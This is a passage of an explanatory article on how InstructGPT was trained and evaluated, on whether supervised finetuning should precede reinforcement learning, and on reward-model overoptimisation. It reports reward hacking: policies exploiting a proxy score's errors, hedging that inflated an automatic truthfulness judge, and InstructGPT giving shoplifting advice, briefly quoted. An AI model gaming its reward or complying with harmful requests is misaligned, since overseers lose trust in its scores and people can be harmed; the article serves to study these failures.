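|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
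| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

SQuADv2 tests reading comprehension and includes questions whose answers are not in the passage. DROP requires some reasoning about a passage, such as finding the second-largest age group from a list of percentages. Both are scored by how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one. The translation score measures overlap with a reference translation, and the HellaSwag score is the percentage of correct choices.

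With worked examples in the prompt, the PPO model scored about 18 points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and 13 points below it on translation. PPO-ptx recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of the losses on DROP and translation, and it scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag. Ouyang and colleagues still list SQuADv2 among the tests where a loss remained. Without worked examples, one did remain, with PPO-ptx scoring 59.9 against GPT-3's 64.3.

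Some scores rose or held steady. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-3 scored 61%, SFT 70%, PPO 71% and PPO-ptx 77%. Scores for judging whether a film review was positive stayed near 94% for all four models. The losses were largest in tasks where the model had to write out an answer or a translation, but the pattern was not fully consistent. On a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, which also required a written answer, the SFT model lost 2 points and the PPO model lost 14.

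The stage at which the losses appeared also depended on model size. On SQuADv2 with worked examples, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 58.9, the SFT model 46.6 and the PPO model 48.1, so the SFT model had already lost slightly more than the PPO model did. The 6-billion-parameter models showed a similar pattern, scoring 62.3, 53.9 and 52.3 respectively. The PPO model scored far below the SFT model only at 175 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning alone therefore explains the losses much better for the largest model than for the smaller ones.

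### The loss on DROP that the mix hardly repaired

The last row of the table, which shows DROP scores without worked examples, differs from the rest. Supervised finetuning lowered the score from 27.5 to 15.8, and PPO lowered it by less than 3 more points. Mixing in pretraining text recovered only about 2 of the 14 points lost across both stages, whereas with worked examples it nearly eliminated the loss on DROP.

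With four solved passages in the prompt, the SFT model scored 35.9, slightly above GPT-3, so it had not lost the ability to answer these questions. It may have learned to answer in a different form. If the correct answer is "25 to 44", the reply "The second largest group was 25 to 44" is right, but the extra words reduce its score to little more than half marks. Solved passages show the model what form to use. Ouyang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it accounts less well for the PPO model, which scored only 27.8 even with solved passages.

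Some evidence also suggests that the SFT baseline exaggerates the damage at the supervised stage. In a separate experiment, researchers trained 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx models for twice the usual number of episodes, using three random seeds. On both DROP and SQuADv2, these models began above GPT-3's score and drifted slightly below it as training continued. The two-epoch starting model, which had trained on some pretraining text, therefore seems to have avoided the losses of the 16-epoch baseline, at least at that size. The drift also means that mixing in pretraining data slowed the loss of ability but didn't stop it. OpenAI did not publish benchmark scores for the 175-billion-parameter starting model, so the table doesn't show how much of the largest model's loss on DROP came from each stage.

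### What the mix cost in truthfulness

Mixing in pretraining text had a price on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative, so the more useful figure is the percentage of answers that are both truthful and informative. These are the results when the prompt began with six sample questions and answers:

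| Parameters | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 19.3% | 26.7% | 52.4% | 28.5% |
| 6 billion | 18.6% | 25.3% | 57.4% | 46.4% |
| 175 billion | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |

Most of the gain in answers that were both truthful and informative came with PPO. At the largest size, supervised finetuning (SFT) raised the share of truthful answers from 28% to 52%, but many of the additional truthful answers were uninformative, so the share that were both hardly changed. Mixing in pretraining data then lowered that share by 6 percentage points at 175 billion parameters, 11 at 6 billion and 24 at 1.3 billion, which left the smallest model with almost none of its advantage over the SFT baseline.

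Mixing in pretraining data could make even large models much less truthful and informative, but the effect depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the 175-billion-parameter PPO model gave truthful and informative answers 59% of the time and PPO-ptx, the version with pretraining data mixed in, only 32%. When they kept that instruction and removed the sample questions, PPO-ptx did better, with 49% to PPO's 38%.

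Ouyang and colleagues warn that training on pretraining data may bring back undesirable behaviour that the data contains. That could explain the loss here, since TruthfulQA is about falsehoods that people often write, but they did not test this explanation.

All these percentages are probably too high for the models trained with human feedback. They come from an automatic judge, a version of GPT-3 finetuned to predict human ratings. Evans, Lin and Hilton, who work on the benchmark, found in early 2022 that this judge overestimated the truthfulness and informativeness of InstructGPT. The model often hedged, with phrases such as "It is difficult to say definitively", and hedging was correlated with truthfulness in the judge's training data. Its long answers also tended to mention relevant facts without asserting them, which could make the answers appear informative.

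Human feedback may have taught InstructGPT to hedge. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to reward humility about uncertain matters, and they suspect that the reward model learned this preference. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say accurately, then offered several possibilities.

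When people rated the TruthfulQA answers, the gains over GPT-3 were small but statistically significant, except that the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues first wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3, but changed this to "more often" in the conference version of the paper. The difference between PPO and PPO-ptx is probably more reliable than either score alone because the same judge marked both, but only if the two models hedged to a similar extent.

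### Invented facts, toxicity and bias

Labellers checked for invented information on tasks such as summarising a supplied text, where the response should contain only information from the source. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. The supervised models (SFT) did best in the announcement, which gives averages over model sizes of 8% for SFT, 17% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3.

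Supervised finetuning thus produced all of the improvement on this measure, and the finished models did worse than the supervised baselines. The supervised models may have done better because the labellers' demonstrations were short, and short answers have less room for made-up claims. Neither publication tests this explanation, but the figures are a reason not to credit human rankings with every improvement between GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

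The toxicity results depended on the instruction. The researchers gave the models the openings of sentences to complete and used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of the completions from 0 to 1. With an instruction to be polite and respectful, InstructGPT was somewhat less toxic, scoring 0.196 against 0.233 for the largest GPT-3. With no such instruction, the scores were almost equal, at 0.234 and 0.231. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT scored 0.400 and GPT-3 scored 0.285. The training had made the model follow both instructions more closely.

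On the same task, labellers rated the SFT baseline the least toxic of the models they assessed. They also liked its completions least and thought they followed least well from the opening. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it may have written very short or broken text. A model can therefore score low on toxicity because it writes little.

To test for bias, the researchers measured how evenly each model divided its probability between paired sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". A score of 1 means no preference. On a set of sentences about occupations and gender, the largest GPT-3 scored 0.735, SFT 0.503, PPO 0.618 and PPO-ptx 0.737. PPO-ptx, the finished model, was about as biased as GPT-3 on this test. The lower scores for SFT and PPO do not necessarily mean stronger stereotyping, because a strong preference against the stereotype also lowers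 the score.

### How much computing each stage took

Finetuning took far less computing than pretraining. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second. Training the SFT model took 4.9, or about 0.13% as much. Training the PPO-ptx model, which used reinforcement learning with pretraining data mixed in, took 60, or about 1.6% of the pretraining total and roughly 12 times as much as the supervised baseline.

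Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing more in alignment was better value than training larger models. The preference results support this for 2022, when a small finetuned model could beat a very large one that had not been finetuned. The cost figures leave out the labellers' wages and the many trial runs, although the researchers say these also came to a fraction of GPT-3's cost.

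Later tests of "InstructGPT" did not always use these models. OpenAI noted that it trained the versions it offered to customers on the same human feedback data but with a slightly different method. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post about a later disclosure by OpenAI, text-davinci-002 had only supervised finetuning, on human demonstrations and on model responses that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Its successor, text-davinci-003, used PPO. Findings about text-davinci-002 are not evidence about reinforcement learning, even where researchers assumed they were.

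### Whose preferences, and which requests

All the preference figures measure agreement with a small group. The labellers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. They followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers and judged responses to requests from OpenAI's customers. For most of the project, OpenAI chose these customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards its own networks. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the models to a specific group, mostly the labellers and researchers, and not to human values in general.

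The labellers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, yet to save money OpenAI had most comparisons labelled by only one person each. Where labellers disagreed, training could not distinguish a real difference in values from a careless mistake, and it pushed the model towards whichever judgement was most common. The labellers also had to guess from the prompt alone what a customer wanted, without knowing how the customer would use the response.

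Ouyang and colleagues thought InstructGPT's greatest limitation might be that it usually followed instructions, even when this could cause harm. In one example, the prompt was a question about how to steal from a grocery store without being caught. GPT-3 produced a list of similar questions, including one about getting away with murder. InstructGPT gave advice, including switching bar codes and bribing an employee. This reflects the training instructions, which prioritized helpfulness. OpenAI left for later work the question of when a model should refuse.

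## Should supervised finetuning come before reinforcement learning or be blended with it?

OpenAI finetuned GPT-3 on demonstrations before starting reinforcement learning. In 2025 several research groups combined the two in a single stage and reported better results on mathematics than with two stages. A study in April 2026 traced much of that advantage to software bugs and weak settings in the two-stage baselines. Once these were fixed, finetuning first gave better mathematics scores, though the evidence comes from small models and tasks with checkable answers.

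### What supervised finetuning gives the next stage

Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the policy produces. In recent work on mathematics and code, the reward usually comes from a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs tests on the code. Researchers call this a verifiable reward, and it needs no reward model. But the program must locate the answer in the response before checking it, so the policy must already write in the expected format. Supervised finetuning (SFT) teaches that format and makes good responses common enough for reinforcement learning to reward them.

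Most of the work in this section uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO without a value function. The policy writes several responses to one prompt, often eight, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Many versions also divide by the spread of the rewards. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If one response in eight is right, its advantage before any such division is 0.875 and each of the others gets −0.125. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

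The chance that a group contains at least one good response depends heavily on how likely such responses were to begin with. For a probability of 0.001 and one of 0.2, the chances are

1 − 0.999⁸ ≈ 0.8%

1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83%

SFT that raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.2 therefore gives reinforcement learning something to work with about a hundred times as often.

The solution methods a model learns during SFT matter as well as its accuracy, because two equally accurate models can have learned different methods. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic in which arbitrary symbols replaced the numbers. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of steps. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. They finetuned one model on solutions that worked forwards through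 the steps, another on solutions that worked backwards, and a third on a random mixture of both.

All three models solved about 80% of problems with two to five steps. Reinforcement learning then used problems with six to nine steps. The forwards model levelled off at about 60% and the backwards model at about 50%, but the mixed model reached at least 95% in all three runs. It had learned to work forwards to find a result and backwards to find a starting number. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new solution method emerge during reinforcement learning. The task is artificial, but it shows that the variety of demonstrations can limit how well a model performs after reinforcement learning, even when SFT scores are about the same.

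### The case for blending

A fixed order may waste effort if SFT and reinforcement learning are good at different things. In *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately with each method and tracked 1,000 questions sorted by difficulty. Reinforcement learning did better on questions the starting model often got right, while SFT did better on those the starting model had failed in all eight attempts. But SFT also made the model fail some questions it had previously solved. These results suggested using demonstrations only for questions the model kept failing during reinforcement learning.

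The mathematics supports the same conclusion. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains how to write the SFT gradient as a reinforcement learning gradient with an unusual reward. The reward is zero unless the response matches the demonstration exactly, in which case it is 1 divided by the policy's current probability of writing that response. If that probability is 0.001, the reward is 1,000, but the policy would write the response only once in a thousand attempts on average, so the two effects cancel out. In practice, SFT computes the gradient directly from the demonstration, so the policy doesn't need to generate a match first.

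This is why SFT can teach a response that the policy would almost never produce on its own. It also pulls the model just as hard towards a response very unlike its own writing, which may disrupt other things the model does well. The blended methods of 2025 tried to control when that pull applies.

### How the blended methods work

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LUFFY, a method that adds an expert's solution to each GRPO group. Each group contains seven responses from the policy and one from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. As the policy learns to solve a question, it imitates the expert less on that question because the expert solution's advantage shrinks. That advantage is 0.875 if all seven of the policy's attempts fail, 0.125 if six succeed (the same as for each successful attempt), and zero if all seven succeed.

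The first version of this method weighted each expert token by the policy's probability of writing it, so unfamiliar tokens hardly counted and the policy mostly reinforced what it would have written anyway. The policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell quickly. Yan and colleagues replaced the weight p with p/(p + 0.1), which multiplies the gradient by about 8 for an expert token with probability 0.01 and by 0.1 for one with probability 0.9, so training concentrates on the unfamiliar tokens.

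ReLIFT, the method of Ma and colleagues, alternates between reinforcement learning and SFT. It runs GRPO, and when every attempt at a question fails, it stores a correct solution from DeepSeek-R1. Once it has enough solutions for a batch, it takes one SFT step on them and returns to GRPO. SFT steps become rarer as the policy improves. When the researchers instead took an SFT step after every GRPO step, on the same questions, training soon collapsed. Taking SFT steps at fixed intervals, or on questions that were not the hardest, gave lower accuracy and longer answers.

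*SRFT* (2025) uses both the supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning losses in every batch, with weights that change with the policy's entropy during training. Its next-token term uses solutions to the task being trained, while OpenAI's used general text.

HPT applies the SFT loss to a question if all of the policy's attempts fail, and GRPO otherwise. Prefix-RFT gives the policy the opening of an expert solution and lets it write the rest.

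LUFFY and ReLIFT had only small reported advantages over the two-stage order. LUFFY averaged 50.1 on six mathematics tests, against 48.2 for SFT followed by reinforcement learning. ReLIFT averaged 52.6 on a slightly different set of tests, against 50.7 and 50.8 for two versions of the two-stage baseline. These margins are about two points, so a modest fault in the baseline could reverse the result.

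### Two bugs in the baselines

*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reports such faults in the software behind the baselines. The more serious one was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. When a batch is too large for a processor's memory, the training program splits it into smaller pieces, computes a gradient for each and adds them up. To save more memory, it can also keep the optimiser's data in the computer's ordinary memory. With that option on, DeepSpeed passed only the first piece's gradient to the optimiser. A program that split 64 examples into eight equal pieces would train the model on eight examples and discard the rest without warning.

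The other bug was in how several programs averaged the SFT loss. Every response token should have equal weight, but these programs averaged the loss within each small batch and then averaged the results across batches. If one batch has 100 response tokens and another has 900, each token in the first counts nine times as much as each token in the second. The error does not affect pretraining, where programs pack text so that every batch has the same number of tokens.

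Limozin and colleagues measured the effect of the bugs by fixing them separately and then together in OpenRLHF, the library that the LUFFY team had used for its SFT baseline. The average score on six tests, five of them in mathematics, was 48.3 with both bugs present. It rose to 49.1 with only the averages fixed, 53.4 with only the optimiser fixed, and 54.0 with both fixed. A separately written program without either bug reached 53.8, which is good evidence that the fixes were correct. DeepSpeed's maintainers have since adopted the optimiser fix.

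The blended methods ran on software that did not use DeepSpeed, so the optimiser bug weakened only the models they were compared with. SRFT's baseline had a different problem, because its developers used a learning rate ten times lower than the other groups and a batch twice as large. Limozin and colleagues got an average of 48.3 with those settings and 53.8 with the LUFFY settings, which cut SRFT's lead over plain SFT from 7.6 points to 2.1.

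They then ran the full two-stage recipe on the roughly 46,000 problems and DeepSeek-R1 solutions that the blended methods used. The table gives average scores for two base models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. "Other subjects" means three tests of science and general knowledge, which the training data did not cover. The LUFFY and ReLIFT rows come from single reruns by Limozin and colleagues, and the last three rows come from the methods' own papers.

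| Method | Mathematics, Qwen | Other subjects, Qwen | Mathematics, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected SFT only | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| Corrected SFT, then 50 GRPO steps | 55.6 | 59.2 | not reported |
| Corrected SFT, then 500 GRPO steps | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |

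On mathematics, the two-stage recipe beat the best blended method by 3.8 points with Qwen and by 22.2 points with Llama. LUFFY scored lower in the rerun than the 50.1 its developers reported, but even 50.1 is below the 52.2 for corrected SFT alone. The 50-step version, which used a higher learning rate, also beat every blended method on mathematics with Qwen. It used about 55% as much compute as LUFFY and 41% as much as ReLIFT.

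The results for Llama fit the arithmetic about groups of eight. Qwen2.5-Math had trained heavily on mathematics, but Llama is a general model and rarely solved these problems unaided. After SFT, Llama got about 60% of the available reward at the start of reinforcement learning. With LUFFY and ReLIFT, it started near zero and never passed 30% in 500 steps. Both methods also used demonstrations, but the model had to learn the basics while most of its own attempts received no reward. The exact gap is uncertain because the published Llama scores for SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT used a simpler prompt format.

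### What the correction leaves open

SRFT still has the best score on other subjects, 62.5 against 59.9 for the two-stage recipe. Most of that lead comes from GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 graduate-level science questions, where SRFT scored 46.4 and the two-stage recipe 40.6, a difference of about a dozen questions. The difference may be real, but it depends on one published score for SRFT, which Limozin and colleagues did not rerun.

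Before the correction, blending seemed to have a much bigger advantage outside mathematics. In the LUFFY paper, the two-stage baseline averaged 44.8 on these three tests, while LUFFY averaged 57.8. Yan and colleagues blamed the baseline's lower score on rigid imitation during SFT. The corrected two-stage recipe scored 59.9 on the same tests. The bugs may not explain the baseline's whole improvement, because the reinforcement learning runs also differed, but the result undermines the claim that a separate SFT stage must make a model generalise badly.

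It is also still untested whether ReLIFT makes better use of a small number of demonstrations, because it used 8,640 and the corrected recipe used the whole set. Ma and colleagues tried SFT on 8,640 demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning, which scored about two points below ReLIFT, but they used a library that both bugs affect. They have not released their exact settings, so it is unclear how much the bugs affected this result. Where demonstrations have to come from paid experts, a fair rerun of that comparison would be more useful than another comparison on the full set.

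Limozin and colleagues also point out that blended training might help if it started from a properly finetuned model. The blended methods' developers did not test this, because they were proposing a replacement for the two stages. All these results concern mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, on models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. A reward model gives a graded score to almost any response, so the responses in a group are less likely to all earn the same score when a policy is trained on human preferences. The argument for a long SFT stage may be weaker for that kind of training.

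Unsolved questions can also be sent to SFT when SFT and reinforcement learning are separate stages. *Learning What to Learn* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models of up to 3 billion parameters. Questions that the model can sometimes answer go to GRPO. When every attempt at a question fails, a stronger model finds the first mistake in one of the attempts and writes a correction and a short new solution, which become examples for the next round of SFT. Before the first round, the researchers also rewrite difficult solutions, filling in steps that a small model could not follow. They report better results than standard SFT, distillation and reinforcement learning baselines on two models.

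### When supervised finetuning goes too far

A longer SFT stage does not always prepare the policy better for reinforcement learning, partly because the policy can become so certain that its eight responses to a prompt are nearly identical.

Two policies with the same accuracy can differ in whether GRPO can improve them. GRPO can improve a policy that has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, because about 99% of its groups of eight answers contain both right and wrong ones. It can't improve a policy that always gets half the questions right and always gets the rest wrong, because none of its groups contain both. He and colleagues therefore judge their SFT stage by whether at least one of eight attempts succeeds, not by the accuracy of a single attempt.

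Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, saw entropy drop sharply after each epoch of ordinary SFT on long mathematical solutions. To address this, they borrowed clipping from PPO. Their method treats every demonstration token as an action with an advantage of 1 and computes the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability under a recent copy of the model. Once the ratio passes 1.28, the token contributes no gradient until the program updates the copy. This keeps each step small, though the model can still move far from where it started over many steps.

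On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been finetuned to follow instructions, proximal SFT scored 47.0 on mathematics and ordinary SFT scored 48.0. The difference was much larger on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions such as length limits. The original model scored 73.9, compared with 73.0 after proximal SFT and 54.4 after ordinary SFT. Adding a KL penalty to ordinary SFT raised the score only to 55.4.

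Reinforcement learning on mathematics did not reverse the loss on IFEval. Afterwards, the model trained with ordinary SFT scored 53.9 on IFEval, while the one trained with proximal SFT scored 73.7. The proximal model was also now slightly ahead on mathematics, at 53.3 to 52.4. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern, losing more than 44 points on IFEval after ordinary SFT and about 8 after proximal SFT.

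The protection depends on keeping the whole stage gentle. When Zhu and colleagues began with a short period of ordinary SFT before switching to the gentler method, they got their best mathematics scores before reinforcement learning, but Qwen's IFEval score fell to 55.1. Their paper predates the discovery of the two bugs, so its SFT baseline is worth checking. The evidence that gentler finetuning improves later reinforcement learning is modest, with a gain of about one point on mathematics for each model. There is stronger evidence that it preserves abilities the new examples do not exercise.

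### Staged recipes in 2026

Developers who publish full recipes have kept SFT before reinforcement learning and made the SFT stage far larger. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open base model with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active per token. Their SFT stage used 9.01 million examples, about 700 times the number of prompts OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The team took the examples from 17 public datasets and commissioned no new human writing. Other language models had written many of the responses.

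Chang and colleagues describe SFT as a stage for building capability rather than a warm-up. Before any reinforcement learning, their model scored 90.8% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and 88.3% on IFEval. The base model's developers had released a finished model trained with reinforcement learning, which scored lower on both tests (84.2% and 83.0%) but higher on GPQA-Diamond (73.9% to 68.2%).

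The team trained for three epochs, but scores on held-out tests stopped improving within the first. The training loss kept falling, from 0.42 at the end of the first epoch to 0.34 at the end of the third, because the model was seeing the same examples again. They therefore started reinforcement learning from a version saved a little over halfway through the run. As with OpenAI's SFT baseline, the loss was a poor guide to when to stop.

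Seven stages of reinforcement learning followed. The first focused on reasoning, and prompt selection mattered a great deal there. The team dropped prompts that a strong outside model could not solve, since these might be faulty. It also dropped prompts that the policy never solved or solved more than 80% of the time. During training, it kept only groups with an average reward above 0 and no higher than 0.8. This stage raised the GPQA-Diamond score from 68.2% to 73.5%, while the changes on AIME were within the noise.

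The next stage, on programming, raised the share of problems solved in a single attempt from 68.6% to 75.9%. The share solved at least once in eight attempts rose only from 85.1% to 87.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from the policy more reliably solving problems it could already sometimes solve. By then, at least 98% of responses already presented their code in the required format, so formatting was not an obstacle.

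ZAYA1-8B, a much smaller model from the American company Zyphra, follows a similar order. Its SFT stage used 660 billion tokens, about 5% as many as all its earlier training, according to *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026). Three quarters of the SFT mixture was long worked reasoning. Zyphra had also included such reasoning in every phase of pretraining, so preparation for reinforcement learning began well before SFT.

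Neither report compares its order with a blended alternative, and Chang and colleagues say that their order worked but that they have not shown it to be best. Both teams used verifiable rewards early and learned judgments of open-ended quality last. The Amazon team did so because a policy can exploit a preference score more easily than a test of whether code runs, and it has less time to learn how if preference scores are introduced late.

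## What does the reward model contribute, and where does it mislead?

OpenAI's recipe had to use the reward model's score during reinforcement learning because it was the only measure of quality available, whereas Amazon's team could leave preference scores until the end of training. The score was useful, since labellers preferred InstructGPT to the supervised baseline. But it predicted what people want imperfectly, and optimising it hard enough makes responses worse.

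### What comparisons add to demonstrations

Judging an answer is usually easier than writing one. A labeller who could not write a good sonnet can often tell which of two is better. Comparisons can therefore reward answers better than any the labeller would have written, while demonstrations limit a model to the level of the people who wrote them. This is why the summarisation models of 2020 could beat the summaries people had written of their own posts.

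Comparisons also provide training signal about the model's own mistakes. Suppose a model finetuned on demonstrations sometimes invents references. The demonstrations contain no invented references, so supervised finetuning doesn't penalize them directly and reduces them only by making the model's writing more like the demonstrations. If a labeller ranks several of the model's answers and puts those with invented references last, the reward model can learn to give such answers low scores, and reinforcement learning then makes them less probable. This works only if the labeller notices that the references are invented.

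The reward model also extends the use of human labels, since it can score any number of new responses without a person reading them. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the process, collecting comparisons on the current best policy to train a new reward model and then a new policy. Since most of their comparisons involved supervised models, their reward model was trained on relatively little of the kind of text that the final policies would write.

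### How well the score predicted a labeller's choice

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward models could predict the preferences of labellers whose rankings were not in the training data. They split their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, rotating the groups and using three random seeds. The reward models picked the preferred response 72.4% of the time for labellers they had trained on and 69.6% of the time for held-out labellers, compared with 50% for random guessing. The drop of less than three points suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences the labellers shared.

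The training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as a colleague's choice would have. That does not mean it had nothing left to learn. Suppose that, on every pair, 84% of labellers would prefer the same response. Two labellers would then agree with probability

0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73

but a model that always sided with the majority would be right 84% of the time. Now suppose that labellers are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. They would still agree 73% of the time, but no model could do better than 73%. The best possible accuracy is therefore somewhere between 73% and 84%, and the agreement rate alone doesn't show where.

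The reward model's accuracy on ordinary responses is also a poor guide to what happens during reinforcement learning. The policy moves towards whatever scores highest, including responses that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. Its errors therefore don't average out over thousands of responses, as random errors largely would.

### When the score rises and quality falls

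Overoptimisation occurs when the learned score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses peaks and then declines. OpenAI had seen this in its work on summaries, but measuring it carefully requires many human judgments at every stage of training. To avoid collecting these, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used another reward model in place of human judges.

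Their "gold" judge, whose scores they treated as the truth, was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. In each pair of responses, it labelled the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, already finetuned on InstructGPT's demonstrations, against each proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores. They used both PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Best-of-n changes no parameters, but its choices differ from the original policy's by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n.

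Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R for the gain in the gold score. The formulas that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The number a measures how much real quality the optimisation gains, and b measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the method and the reward model.

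This example uses reinforcement learning with the invented values a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The table uses 0.25d for the proxy score because Gao and colleagues found that the score rose roughly in proportion to d, though no simple formula fitted it well.

| KL divergence | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 1.85 | 0.74 |
| 144 | 12 | 3.00 | 0.62 |
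| 400 | 20 | 5.00 | 0.01 |

The gold score peaks where log d = a/b − 1, which here gives d = e² ≈ 7.4. By the last row, the proxy score is more than twice what it was at that peak, but the responses are no better than before training. A developer who watched only the proxy score would see steady progress.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

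One example illustrates these errors. The policy generated many answers to the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a small proxy scored them. Among 10 candidates, the proxy's top-scoring answer was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Among 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The top answers from much larger samples were better again, so the smooth curves hold only for averages over many questions.

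Random error alone can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. True quality then rises half as much as the proxy score, so the policy never gets worse. For quality to fall, the proxy must be systematically wrong about unusual responses. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

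Larger reward models reduced b. More comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same ones gave no benefit. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller policy because it started from a better position, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

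The formula can also be used to estimate how much fresh comparisons might help. If developers covered the same distance in k stages, training a new reward model for each, the gold score would rise by a further b × d × log k. With the values above and four stages, the gain is about 1.0, on top of the 0.74 at the single-stage peak. This calculation assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption, and they expect the calculation to fail if the stages become too short.

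Their design measures only the gap between the proxy and the source of its labels, so it can miss problems in the labels themselves. Ziegler and colleagues' summariser copied whole sentences because labellers preferred the copies, and even a perfectly accurate reward model would not have corrected that. If people reward the wrong thing, the gold score can keep rising along with the proxy score.

### How far more comparisons can help

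Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects their curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, in which the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit.

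The argument treats alignment as choosing the best of many random draws from responses whose quality is assumed to follow a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and carry no information about any others. If a fraction p of responses are relevant to a given prompt, the comparisons can help choose among about 2pM. The best of that many draws lies, on average, no more than about √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations above the mean. With 300,000 comparisons and p at 0.01, the limit is 4.2 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.7. A separate argument shows that a policy with a divergence of K cannot gain more than √(2K) standard deviations, which matches the early rise Gao and colleagues measured.

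To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the sample size at which best-of-n gave the highest gold score. With the smallest proxies, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that sample size, against 57.1% for M itself. Log M explained 99.0%, and the data could not distinguish it from the square root. With the larger proxies, the square root fit better when the labels were free of noise. The pattern also held, though with a looser fit, when the researchers added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels.

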